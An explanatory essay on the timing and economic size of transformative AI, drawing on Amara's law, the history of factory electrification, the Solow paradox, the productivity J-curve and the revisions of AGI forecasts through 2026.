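# Will the Singularity Come Later Than Expected but Change More? The Timing and Size of Transformative AI

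## What does it mean to say the singularity will be later but larger?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence makes technological change too fast or too large to predict beforehand. Some people who think about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect the singularity to arrive later than enthusiasts predict but to change the world more than most people imagine. Two of them are Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate all work. In the podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked them when AI would be able to do everything a person can do remotely. Erdil said around 2045, and Besiroglu said somewhat sooner. Both still expect economic growth to speed up enormously.

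### The basic terms

The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1966. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" for the moment when technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030 (*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, 1993). He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in a remark about ever faster progress, but thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. In his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge called events beyond that point "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005)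 helped popularize the idea.

SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that in mathematics, a singularity is a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity. Believing in an economic singularity doesn't require believing in infinite output. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that infinite output is physically impossible, but that growth could still accelerate strongly.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, speeding up progress. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) shows that doubling every two years would not be enough. Machine intelligence would then take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is fast but not explosive. Most authors therefore assume hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate itself keeps rising. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence takes 7.5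 months to double, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such growth to last, partly because good ideas tend to get harder to find. Besiroglu rejects the concept for a different reason. He compares it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when changes in farming, law, finance and cities also mattered. So a person can expect a very large change without expecting an intelligence explosion.

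Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Some definitions require less than others, and the choice of definition greatly changes the forecast date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, requires only that AI can do "most economically valuable work". It also reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers two questions that sound nearly the same to a layman. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

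Holden Karnofsky (2016) coined the term "transformative AI" at the foundation Open Philanthropy for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later found that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it, because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had accustomed them to something much smaller. The foundation meant a change on the scale of the first industrial revolution, which moved measures of human well-being and power far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. *The Economics of p(doom)* defines the term by capability rather than effects, as machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. Two forecasts of "transformative AI by 2040" may therefore refer to different events.

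Explosive growth is economic growth about ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, count a year as explosive if inflation-adjusted world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak excludes a quick recovery from a disaster that halved output. At 30 percent a year, an economy doubles in about two years and eight months. In Patel's subtitle for his interview, the economy doubles every year, which means annual growth of 100 percent.

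### Date, speed, lag and size

AI forecasts often conflate when a capability will arrive, how fast takeoff will be, how long the economic effects will take to follow, and how large those effects will be.

The date is the year in which an AI system first has a specified capability, even if only inside the company that built it. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or from a modest economic effect to a far larger one. Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent machines. He calls minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades or more slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast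 by any historical standard.

The lag is the time between a working capability and a visible change in output, wages or employment. American factories began to electrify two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, Sarma and colleagues note, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory, so ChatGPT's rapid adoption doesn't show that the lag will be short. But software spreads more easily than wiring, and sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself, so the old lags may be a poor guide. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The lag could be long even if AI improves quickly, with machines in a few laboratories far surpassing human ability while the economy outside barely changes.

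The size of AI's economic effect depends largely on whether AI raises the level of output once or raises its growth rate permanently. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares two published estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add a total of 1.25 percent to output over ten years, at the midpoint of his range. After a one-time gain like this, growth returns to its old rate. In a scenario from the economists Korinek and Suh, full automation over twenty years raises growth from about 2 percent a year to 18 percent, and the 2026 paper assumes that it stays there. Output would then double roughly every four years. That growth rate is still below the 30 percent that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive.

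For a few years, nobody could tell a one-time rise in the level of output from a lasting rise in its growth rate. Suppose automation made an economy ten times larger over eight years and then added nothing more. Growth would be about 33 percent a year, fast enough to count as explosive, and would return to normal in the ninth year. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves acknowledge that a burst of rapid automation might produce only a temporary surge.

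### Later than whose expectation?

"Later" means later than some forecast, and the forecasts have been changing. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years off. By May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or so, and according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* he has since moved to 2028 or 2029. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, has AI plausibly overtaking people by 2027. Its forecasters judged in February 2026 that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace they expected, and Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) gives their new, later range as 2029 to 2032. AGI in 2033 would be later than Hassabis now expects but within the range he gave in December 2025.

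Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past year and a half. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions, including his own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI most, together with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The few who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were only slightly off. What they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is evidence against the view that AI always disappoints. It is weaker evidence against a date like 2045, because a year and a half of good progress is compatible with a long wait for the last few abilities that a remote worker needs.

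So the claim has to mean later than the heads of AI companies and the writers of scenarios such as *AI 2027* expect, which at present means some time after the early 2030s. But "larger" has to mean larger than most people imagine, because some predictions from AI company heads are already hard to exceed. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports a podcast in which Hassabis describes AGI as ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Compared with his view, the claim is only that the singularity will come later. He does hold a similar view on a smaller scale, since he thinks AI is somewhat overhyped for the coming year and still very underappreciated over about ten years.

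Some writers defend other combinations of date and size. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are known for the view that AI is a "normal technology". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) summarises this as the view that AI's effects will be profound, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI would have no immediate impact, that firms will need many further innovations before they can use it well, and that even a long-run transformation of the economy is uncertain. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania grants that the people who predicted very fast progress were right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are.

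| | Smaller effects | Larger effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sooner** | Hanania: AI has improved as fast as its builders forecast, without the disruption they forecast | Hassabis: AGI in 2028 or 2029, with ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution |
| **Later** | Narayanan and Kapoor: slow diffusion, and a transformation that may never come | Erdil: full automation of remote work around 2045, then explosive growth |

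The people in the left-hand column fit it only loosely. Hanania describes the present more than he forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think it is crazy to call o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, AGI already, so they expect only the effects to come late. If the table sorted people only by the date of the capability, they would be one row higher.

### Two economies

In a made-up example, two economies both stand at 100 in 2030. One grows 5 percent a year from then on. The other grows 2 percent a year until 2045 and 30 percent a year after that, so it falls behind at first but eventually becomes the larger of the two.

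| Year | 5 percent throughout | 2 percent, then 30 percent from 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100 | 100 |
| 2045 | 208 | 135 |
| 2047 | 229 | 227 |
| 2050 | 265 | 500 |
| 2055 | 339 | 1,855 |

After fifteen years the late starter is behind by 208 to 135. It catches up about two years later, and by 2055 it is more than five times as large. A longer delay makes little difference. If the fast growth began in 2055 instead of 2045, catching up would take about 3.4 years instead of two. The growth rate matters more. At 10 percent, the late starter would need over nine years to close the 2045 gap.

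How long the fast growth lasts also matters. One year of it, followed by a return to 2 percent, would never close the gap. Five years would put the late starter well ahead in 2050, but if its growth then fell back to 2 percent while its rival kept growing at 5 percent, the rival would pass it again around 2072. A modest but lasting advantage in growth eventually outweighs even a huge one-off rise in the level of output.

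The 30 percent in the example is purely an assumption. Economists' models do not determine the figure. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which reviews them, calls output paths after AGI "radically assumption-sensitive". Erdil and Besiroglu, who are more open to the idea than most, give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, and they warn against placing much confidence in that estimate.

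The slow years still matter, because by the time the two economies are the same size, the late starter has produced less in total. The shortfall is about five and a half times what either economy produced in 2030, and the late starter does not make it up until 2051. People who grew old or died in the meantime never benefit from that recovery, and a comparison of end points leaves them out.

### Three premises

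The claim that the singularity will be later but larger has three parts, and a person can accept one without the others.

The first claim is that the singularity will come later than expected. The evidence on this includes how past forecasts have fared, which abilities AI systems still lack, and how long firms take to adopt technology that already works. The second claim is that the singularity will be larger than expected. Judging this requires growth theory and an estimate of how much of the economy's work machines can take over. The two claims are separate, so someone could be certain that AGI will arrive in 2045 and still have no idea whether the economy would then grow by 3 percent a year or 30 percent.

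The third premise is that the singularity will be larger because it is later. The example of the two economies doesn't support this. An economy that grew 30 percent a year from 2030 would reach about 5,100 by 2045, while the late starter would be at 135, so delay only reduces output there. For delay to make the change larger, something has to build up during the wait. Vinge hinted at a candidate in 1993. He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and concluded that machines would not become self-aware until their hardware was already substantially more powerful than a brain. If the breakthrough came late for this reason, a great deal of computing power would already be available. But the cause of the delay may also limit AI's effect after it arrives. If AI is late because some kinds of work are very hard to automate, that work may keep limiting output.

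Without this third premise, the claim is only two separate forecasts. If the two were independent and each had a 50% chance of coming true, there would be a 25% chance that both would.

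## Do people usually expect new technology too soon and too small?

Amara's law is a saying that people overestimate what a new technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. If the saying is reliable, then enthusiasts probably expect too much of AI in the next few years, and most people probably expect too little of it in the next few decades. That would support the claim that the singularity will come later than expected but change more.

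Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* dates his wording to 1978 but cites no document. The science writer Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, says the date and context are unclear and reports that Amara's colleagues remember the idea from the 1960s or 1970s. Farnam Street's *Gates' Law* explains that some people call it Gates' law because Bill Gates made a similar remark. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider printed a version in *Libraries of the Future* in 1965. He wrote that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten, which is more specific than Amara's "short run" and "long run". Licklider already called this "a modern maxim", so he probably didn't invent it either.

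Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a column from June 2026, offers a separate explanation for each error. People overestimate the early effects because they overlook friction. Purchasing departments, compatibility checks, training and staff who like their routines all slow the adoption of a new product. The MP3 format made music files small enough to send over the internet, but at first there were no licences or payment systems for it, and the record industry's revenues fell. An observer at that point could reasonably have called digital music oversold. Over the next two decades, companies such as Apple and Spotify put the missing licences and payment systems in place.

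People underestimate the later effects because they overlook how changes compound. Suppose a technology raises output by 3 percent a year. Someone who adds up the yearly gains expects 15 percent after five years, close to the true figure of 16. After forty years the same method gives 120 percent, but output has actually risen by 226 percent. The error becomes this large only if the technology keeps raising output each year, rather than raising it by 3 percent once.

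### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David made the electric motor the standard example of a long delay, and economists still cite it when they forecast the effects of AI. American manufacturers probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883 (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Thomas Edison had begun selling electric power a year earlier. Most motors then had less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague introduced stronger ones in 1885, but large factories still found steam cheaper. In 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light (David 1990). David imagined an observer in 1900 remarking that dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, were visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

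In factories at the time, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or even the whole factory.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. An engineering professor who visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895 found one motor driving 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. Later, owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. Finally they gave every machine its own motor, a system called unit drive, and no longer needed shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved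 straight through the plant. Buildings could be lighter and have a single storey, because the walls no longer had to support the shafting. Managers could also change one department without stopping the others.

The horsepower figures below come from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, and the productivity figures from Devine.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory horsepower | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
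|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4.5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 55% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 82% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28 percent in the twenty years to 1919, while electric motors went from almost nothing to more than half of factory power. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72 percent, and output per unit of capital began to rise after falling for decades. So most of the gain came about forty years after the first factory motor, when electricity was already the main source of power.

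*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the delay mainly to old factories that still worked well enough to make replacing them unprofitable. Electricity from regional utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. In the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good, firms built new plants around unit drive. The delay was therefore partly a wait for better motors and cheaper power, and partly a wait for new factories. With AI, too, it is unclear how much of the delay comes from the technology and how much from its adoption, and some critics regard slow diffusion as an excuse for missing capability.

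Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, checked this history against records of individual factories in North Carolina. In 1905, 5 percent of the state's cotton mills used electricity and 82 percent used steam. By 1926, 83 percent used electricity. Damron followed the same mills over time, because the more productive ones may have been the first to afford motors, which would distort a simple comparison of electric and non-electric mills. Mills that electrified gained output and productivity relative to the rest. Factories with water power switched less often than those with steam, which he attributes to the money already spent on waterworks. Corporations switched more often than partnerships and single owners, perhaps because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made switching more likely, but only within about 30 kilometres.

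Electricity was only one cause of the productivity surge in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, adjusted for inflation, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. For this reason, David and Wright think technology alone cannot explain the surge. In the studies that Damron cites, electrification accounts for between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) from 1919 to 1929.

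### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox or productivity paradox. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966 but by only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989, while computers were spreading.

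Some economists thought the statistics were missing real gains. Others thought that enthusiasts had oversold computers, or that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. David quotes figures on their scale from the economist Daniel Sichel. Around 1990, computer hardware earned about 0.9 percent of national income and software about 0.7 percent. Although the stocks of both were growing by 15 percent a year or more, together they could add only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. David accepted the arithmetic but didn't think it explained why TFP growth had collapsed.

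David preferred to explain the paradox by a slow transition, like the one to electricity. Firms had to change their equipment, skills and organisation together, which usually takes decades. In the meantime they would waste money on methods they later abandoned. David called himself a cautious optimist and said the productivity gains were not assured. In his earlier essay *Computer and Dynamo*, he had also warned readers against taking the comparison with electricity too literally.

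Productivity growth did recover, with output per hour in American business growing by about 2.5 percent a year from 1995 to 1998, compared with 1.5 percent in the first half of the decade. That fits David's explanation, but in January 2000 he reported that many economists still suspected the upswing was temporary. Growth slowed again in the mid-2000s. Computers may have given the economy a long one-time lift rather than a permanently higher growth rate.

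### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) combines the ideas of a slow transition and faulty measurement. To use a new technology well, firms have to invest in things such as new procedures and training. National accounts often miss these investments because they produce nothing that anyone can sell or easily count. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high when the investments later raise output.

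In a made-up example, a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For five years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the firm around a new technology. Statisticians see 90 units from 100 workers and conclude that productivity has fallen by 10 percent. But if the reorganisation is worth the 50 units those ten workers would have made, they are still producing the equivalent of 10 units a year.

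After five years the firm has know-how worth 50 units. All 100 workers then go back to making goods, and the know-how, with a return of 20 percent a year, adds 10 units to their output. Statisticians now count 110 units from 100 workers, a rise of 22 percent in one year, but they miss the 10 units' worth of know-how that the firm uses each year, which brings its total inputs to 110 as well.

| | Before | Years 1 to 5 | Year 6 onwards |
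|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Uncounted investment | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Productivity with the know-how counted | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The example assumes no real improvement, so the whole dip and rise is an accounting error. If the workers made 121 units from year six, true productivity would be 10 percent higher than before, and measured productivity would be 21 percent higher.

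Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed, once they count the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software. If they are right, part of the Solow paradox came from failing to measure gains that had already happened.

A dip in measured productivity doesn't prove that a rise is coming. If the reorganisation in the example had failed, statisticians would have seen the same 90 units for five years, and then 100 units instead of 110. People who expect a J-curve from AI therefore need some other reason to think that today's investments will pay off.

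### Testing the law

The history of electric motors mostly covers what happened, not the expectations that Amara's law describes. David did record some expectations, but they don't fit the law well. By 1900 farsighted engineers correctly foresaw that electricity would transform factories, shops and homes. David calls the typical error of enthusiasts "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age, because they see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. In his account, those who underestimate a technology's long-run effects are often observers reacting to early disappointment. Digitopoly instead attributes both errors to the same technologists. If David is right, the law combines different mistakes made by two groups of people.

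The law is also hard to refute because it doesn't specify when the short run ends. In a passage from his later book *How Innovation Works* that Zender copied into online reading notes, Ridley writes that people expect too much of an innovation over ten years, too little over twenty, and about the right amount over fifteen. Electric motors were slower. In 1904, about twenty years after the first one, they supplied only 12 percent of American factory power. A defender of the law can reply that the short run was longer for electricity, but could say the same of any technology that has disappointed so far.

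Nuclear power has disappointed for much longer than electric motors did, some seventy years compared with the roughly forty between the first factory motor and the surge of the 1920s. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear plants supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and about a tenth today. Supersonic passenger travel did worse. Concorde entered service in 1976, only fourteen flew for airlines, and the last ones retired in 2003 without a successor. In both cases enthusiasts overestimated what the technology would achieve in the long run as well as the short run.

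People who illustrate Amara's law usually choose electricity, computers or the internet, all of which succeeded. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its successes. Suppose experts forecast an eventual effect of 50 for each of ten new technologies. Eight have no effect and two have an effect of 250. The average effect is 50, so the experts were right on average. But a historian who looks only at the two successes will find that the experts underestimated both by a factor of five.

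A fair test would use forecasts written down in advance, with dates and amounts, and would include technologies that failed. Todd's scoring of AI forecasts is a small step toward this, but it covers only the short run, and mainly what AI systems could do rather than their effects. Most of those forecasters expected too little, whereas Amara's law predicts that people expect too much in the short run.

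The history of electricity is good evidence that a technology can work for decades before it changes productivity much, but it doesn't support a forecast of explosive growth. During the 1920s, total factor productivity (TFP) rose by 76 percent in American manufacturing, but by only about 22 percent in the private economy as a whole, or 2 percent a year. Over longer periods that acceleration disappears, because TFP grew at nearly the same rate from 1890 to 1929 as from 1929 to 1966. Electricity may have kept growth from slowing, but it didn't permanently raise the growth rate.

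## Has the predicted date kept slipping?

People have published predicted dates for human-level AI since 1950. The oldest forecasts set the date too early. In recent years forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier, and the largest changes were to earlier dates.

### The early predictions

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people who exchange written messages with it can't tell it from a human. He expected machines to pass this test 30 percent of the time by 2000. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century, but neither prediction had come true when the century ended.

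In 1993 Vinge mentioned a complaint by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claims for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be postponed forever, so Vinge gave a fixed window of 2005 to 2030, which is still open. Kurzweil also chose fixed years, and for two decades he has predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045.

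Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. If the joke were true, the expected date would slip by one year every year. Their collection had 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". They found little support for another idea, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

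The paper also concluded that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, but this rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data never sorted people by expertise. The authors had apparently used a column about how each person had arrived at a prediction instead. Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the mistake in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*.

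Armstrong then counted the predictions again by occupation and still found the cluster. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. The joke fits some groups much better than others. People who publish predictions may also be unusually optimistic. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most seem to have correctly thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

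Armstrong and Sotala were also struck that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. That resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the failures were bound to be mostly short-range predictions. By 2012, a twenty-year prediction made in 1970 could have failed, but a sixty-year one could not.

Their more lasting point is that people become good at forecasting when they soon find out whether they were right, but most experts who predicted human-level AI got no feedback. Forecasters now get some from intermediate results, such as the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, and they revise their dates several times a year.

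### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, have kept an unusually full record of how their forecasts changed. The table gives each man's median date for AGI, the date by which he thought it had a 50 percent chance of arriving. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 figures apply the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported.

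| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | not known |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The earliest figures are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 is a guess based on the 30 percent chance he gave to 2040, and Lifland's 2060 was for transformative AI. Even so, both men moved their dates decades closer before *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025.

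Kokotajlo's date then slipped for a while. In December 2022 he thought AGI was about four and a half years away. Three years later, in January 2026, he thought it was almost five years away. He had said in November 2025 that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland's date slipped by more, partly because he and his colleagues had corrected errors in their forecasting model.

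Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing an old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median. The median comes later than the mode when a forecaster thinks AGI will probably come soon but might take many decades. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's moved about three and a half.

The dates then moved closer again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new medians for the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved this date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence came from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of programming task that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled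 person would need. Both men now thought this length was doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he lowered his estimate of the task length required for an automated coder from three years to one.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates slightly earlier again. The AI Futures Project judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from about 65 percent in the spring. The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The earlier forecasts didn't make clear whether they assumed this, so the two sets are not strictly comparable.

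The biggest recent revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group's estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

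Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates more broadly that progress has roughly doubled in speed, and guesses that about 80 percent of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if such gains compound, with each better model speeding up work on the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

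Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. The report also covers only one company and mainly tasks that are easy to measure.

The size of the revision is a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the *AI 2027* team's model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues admit they don't yet know why the model was wrong. They wrote the post quickly and say it may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

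The forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so the actual date could be later even if the forecast is right about what is possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

### Other forecasters and other expectations

Other groups' forecasts have also moved, though not all in the same direction. The median date for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus has moved later, and as of July 2026 it was August 2028. That is still much earlier than 2041, the date Lifland gave on the site in 2020.

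AI researchers' forecasts moved sharply earlier between 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year before, the medians were 2060 and 2164. No change in AI over that year obviously accounts for the 48-year shift in the second median, which suggests that researchers don't hold such distant dates very firmly.

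In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert on its panel put AGI at 2050, and the median superforecaster at 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80 percent likely. The experts' forecast therefore amounts to roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, half of that 80 percent. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

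Erdil has also moved his date closer, although he remains one of the later forecasters. He discussed the change in a podcast with Matthew Barnett when both were researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. In November 2023 he thought AI able to do any remote job was about 40 years away, and about a year and a half later he thought it was about 30 years away. His main reason was that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. He had predicted that leading companies might earn 30 to 100 billion dollars a year in about ten years, but he now thought 2028 or 2029 was more likely.

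In the same conversation, Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way", since all his recent revisions had moved his date earlier. If forecasters can tell which way their next revision will go, they should make it now. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised his date often enough to see a bias. Kokotajlo's revisions have changed direction twice, from earlier to later in 2025 and back to earlier in 2026, so simply pushing his forecasts further in the direction of the last change would not have improved them.

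Whether AI is late therefore depends on which forecast is the standard. If AGI arrived in January 2031, it would be on time by the forecast Kokotajlo made in January 2026, about three and a half years late by the one he made in January 2025, and almost forty years early by the one he made in 2018. It would also be nearly two decades earlier than the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted.

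### Higher thresholds have later dates

A person can give different dates for different events without changing their beliefs about AI. Kurzweil's two dates are sixteen years apart because passing the Turing test demands much less than a singularity. On Metaculus, the median date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, about four years after the median for "weakly general AI", which has to meet less strict conditions.

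The conversation between Erdil and Barnett shows how this works when the threshold is economic growth. They gave these median times, counted from about the spring of 2025:

| Event | Barnett | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| AI capable enough to make 30 percent growth possible | 10 to 15 years, perhaps less | not given |
| AI that can do any job that could be done remotely | not given | about 30 years |
| Growth above 5 percent a year for a couple of years | 10 to 15 years | about 35 years |
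| Growth above 30 percent a year | about 20 years, perhaps slightly more | not given |

The figures are spoken estimates. Erdil's estimate of 30 years implies a date of about 2055, but he told Patel it would be around 2045 for what sounds like the same ability. A gap of a few years between two such dates may therefore mean little.

Barnett explained why his date for 30 percent growth is later than his date for the capability. Even if AI matched humans at everything and was cheap to run, he would be only 70 to 80 percent sure that such growth would follow. To see how this doubt delays the date, suppose the capability has a 5.4 percent chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. That gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving within 12.5 years, the middle of Barnett's range. Suppose also that 30 percent growth follows immediately if it follows at all.

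If Barnett is 75 percent sure that 30 percent growth will follow the capability, the chance of that growth by any given year is three-quarters of the chance that the capability has arrived. At that level of confidence, the chance of growth reaches 50 percent only when the capability is two-thirds likely to have arrived, which takes about 20 years.

| Confidence that the capability would bring 30 percent growth | Median time until 30 percent growth |
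|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 years |
| 80% | 18 years |
| 70% | 23 years |
| 60% | 32 years |
| 50% | never |

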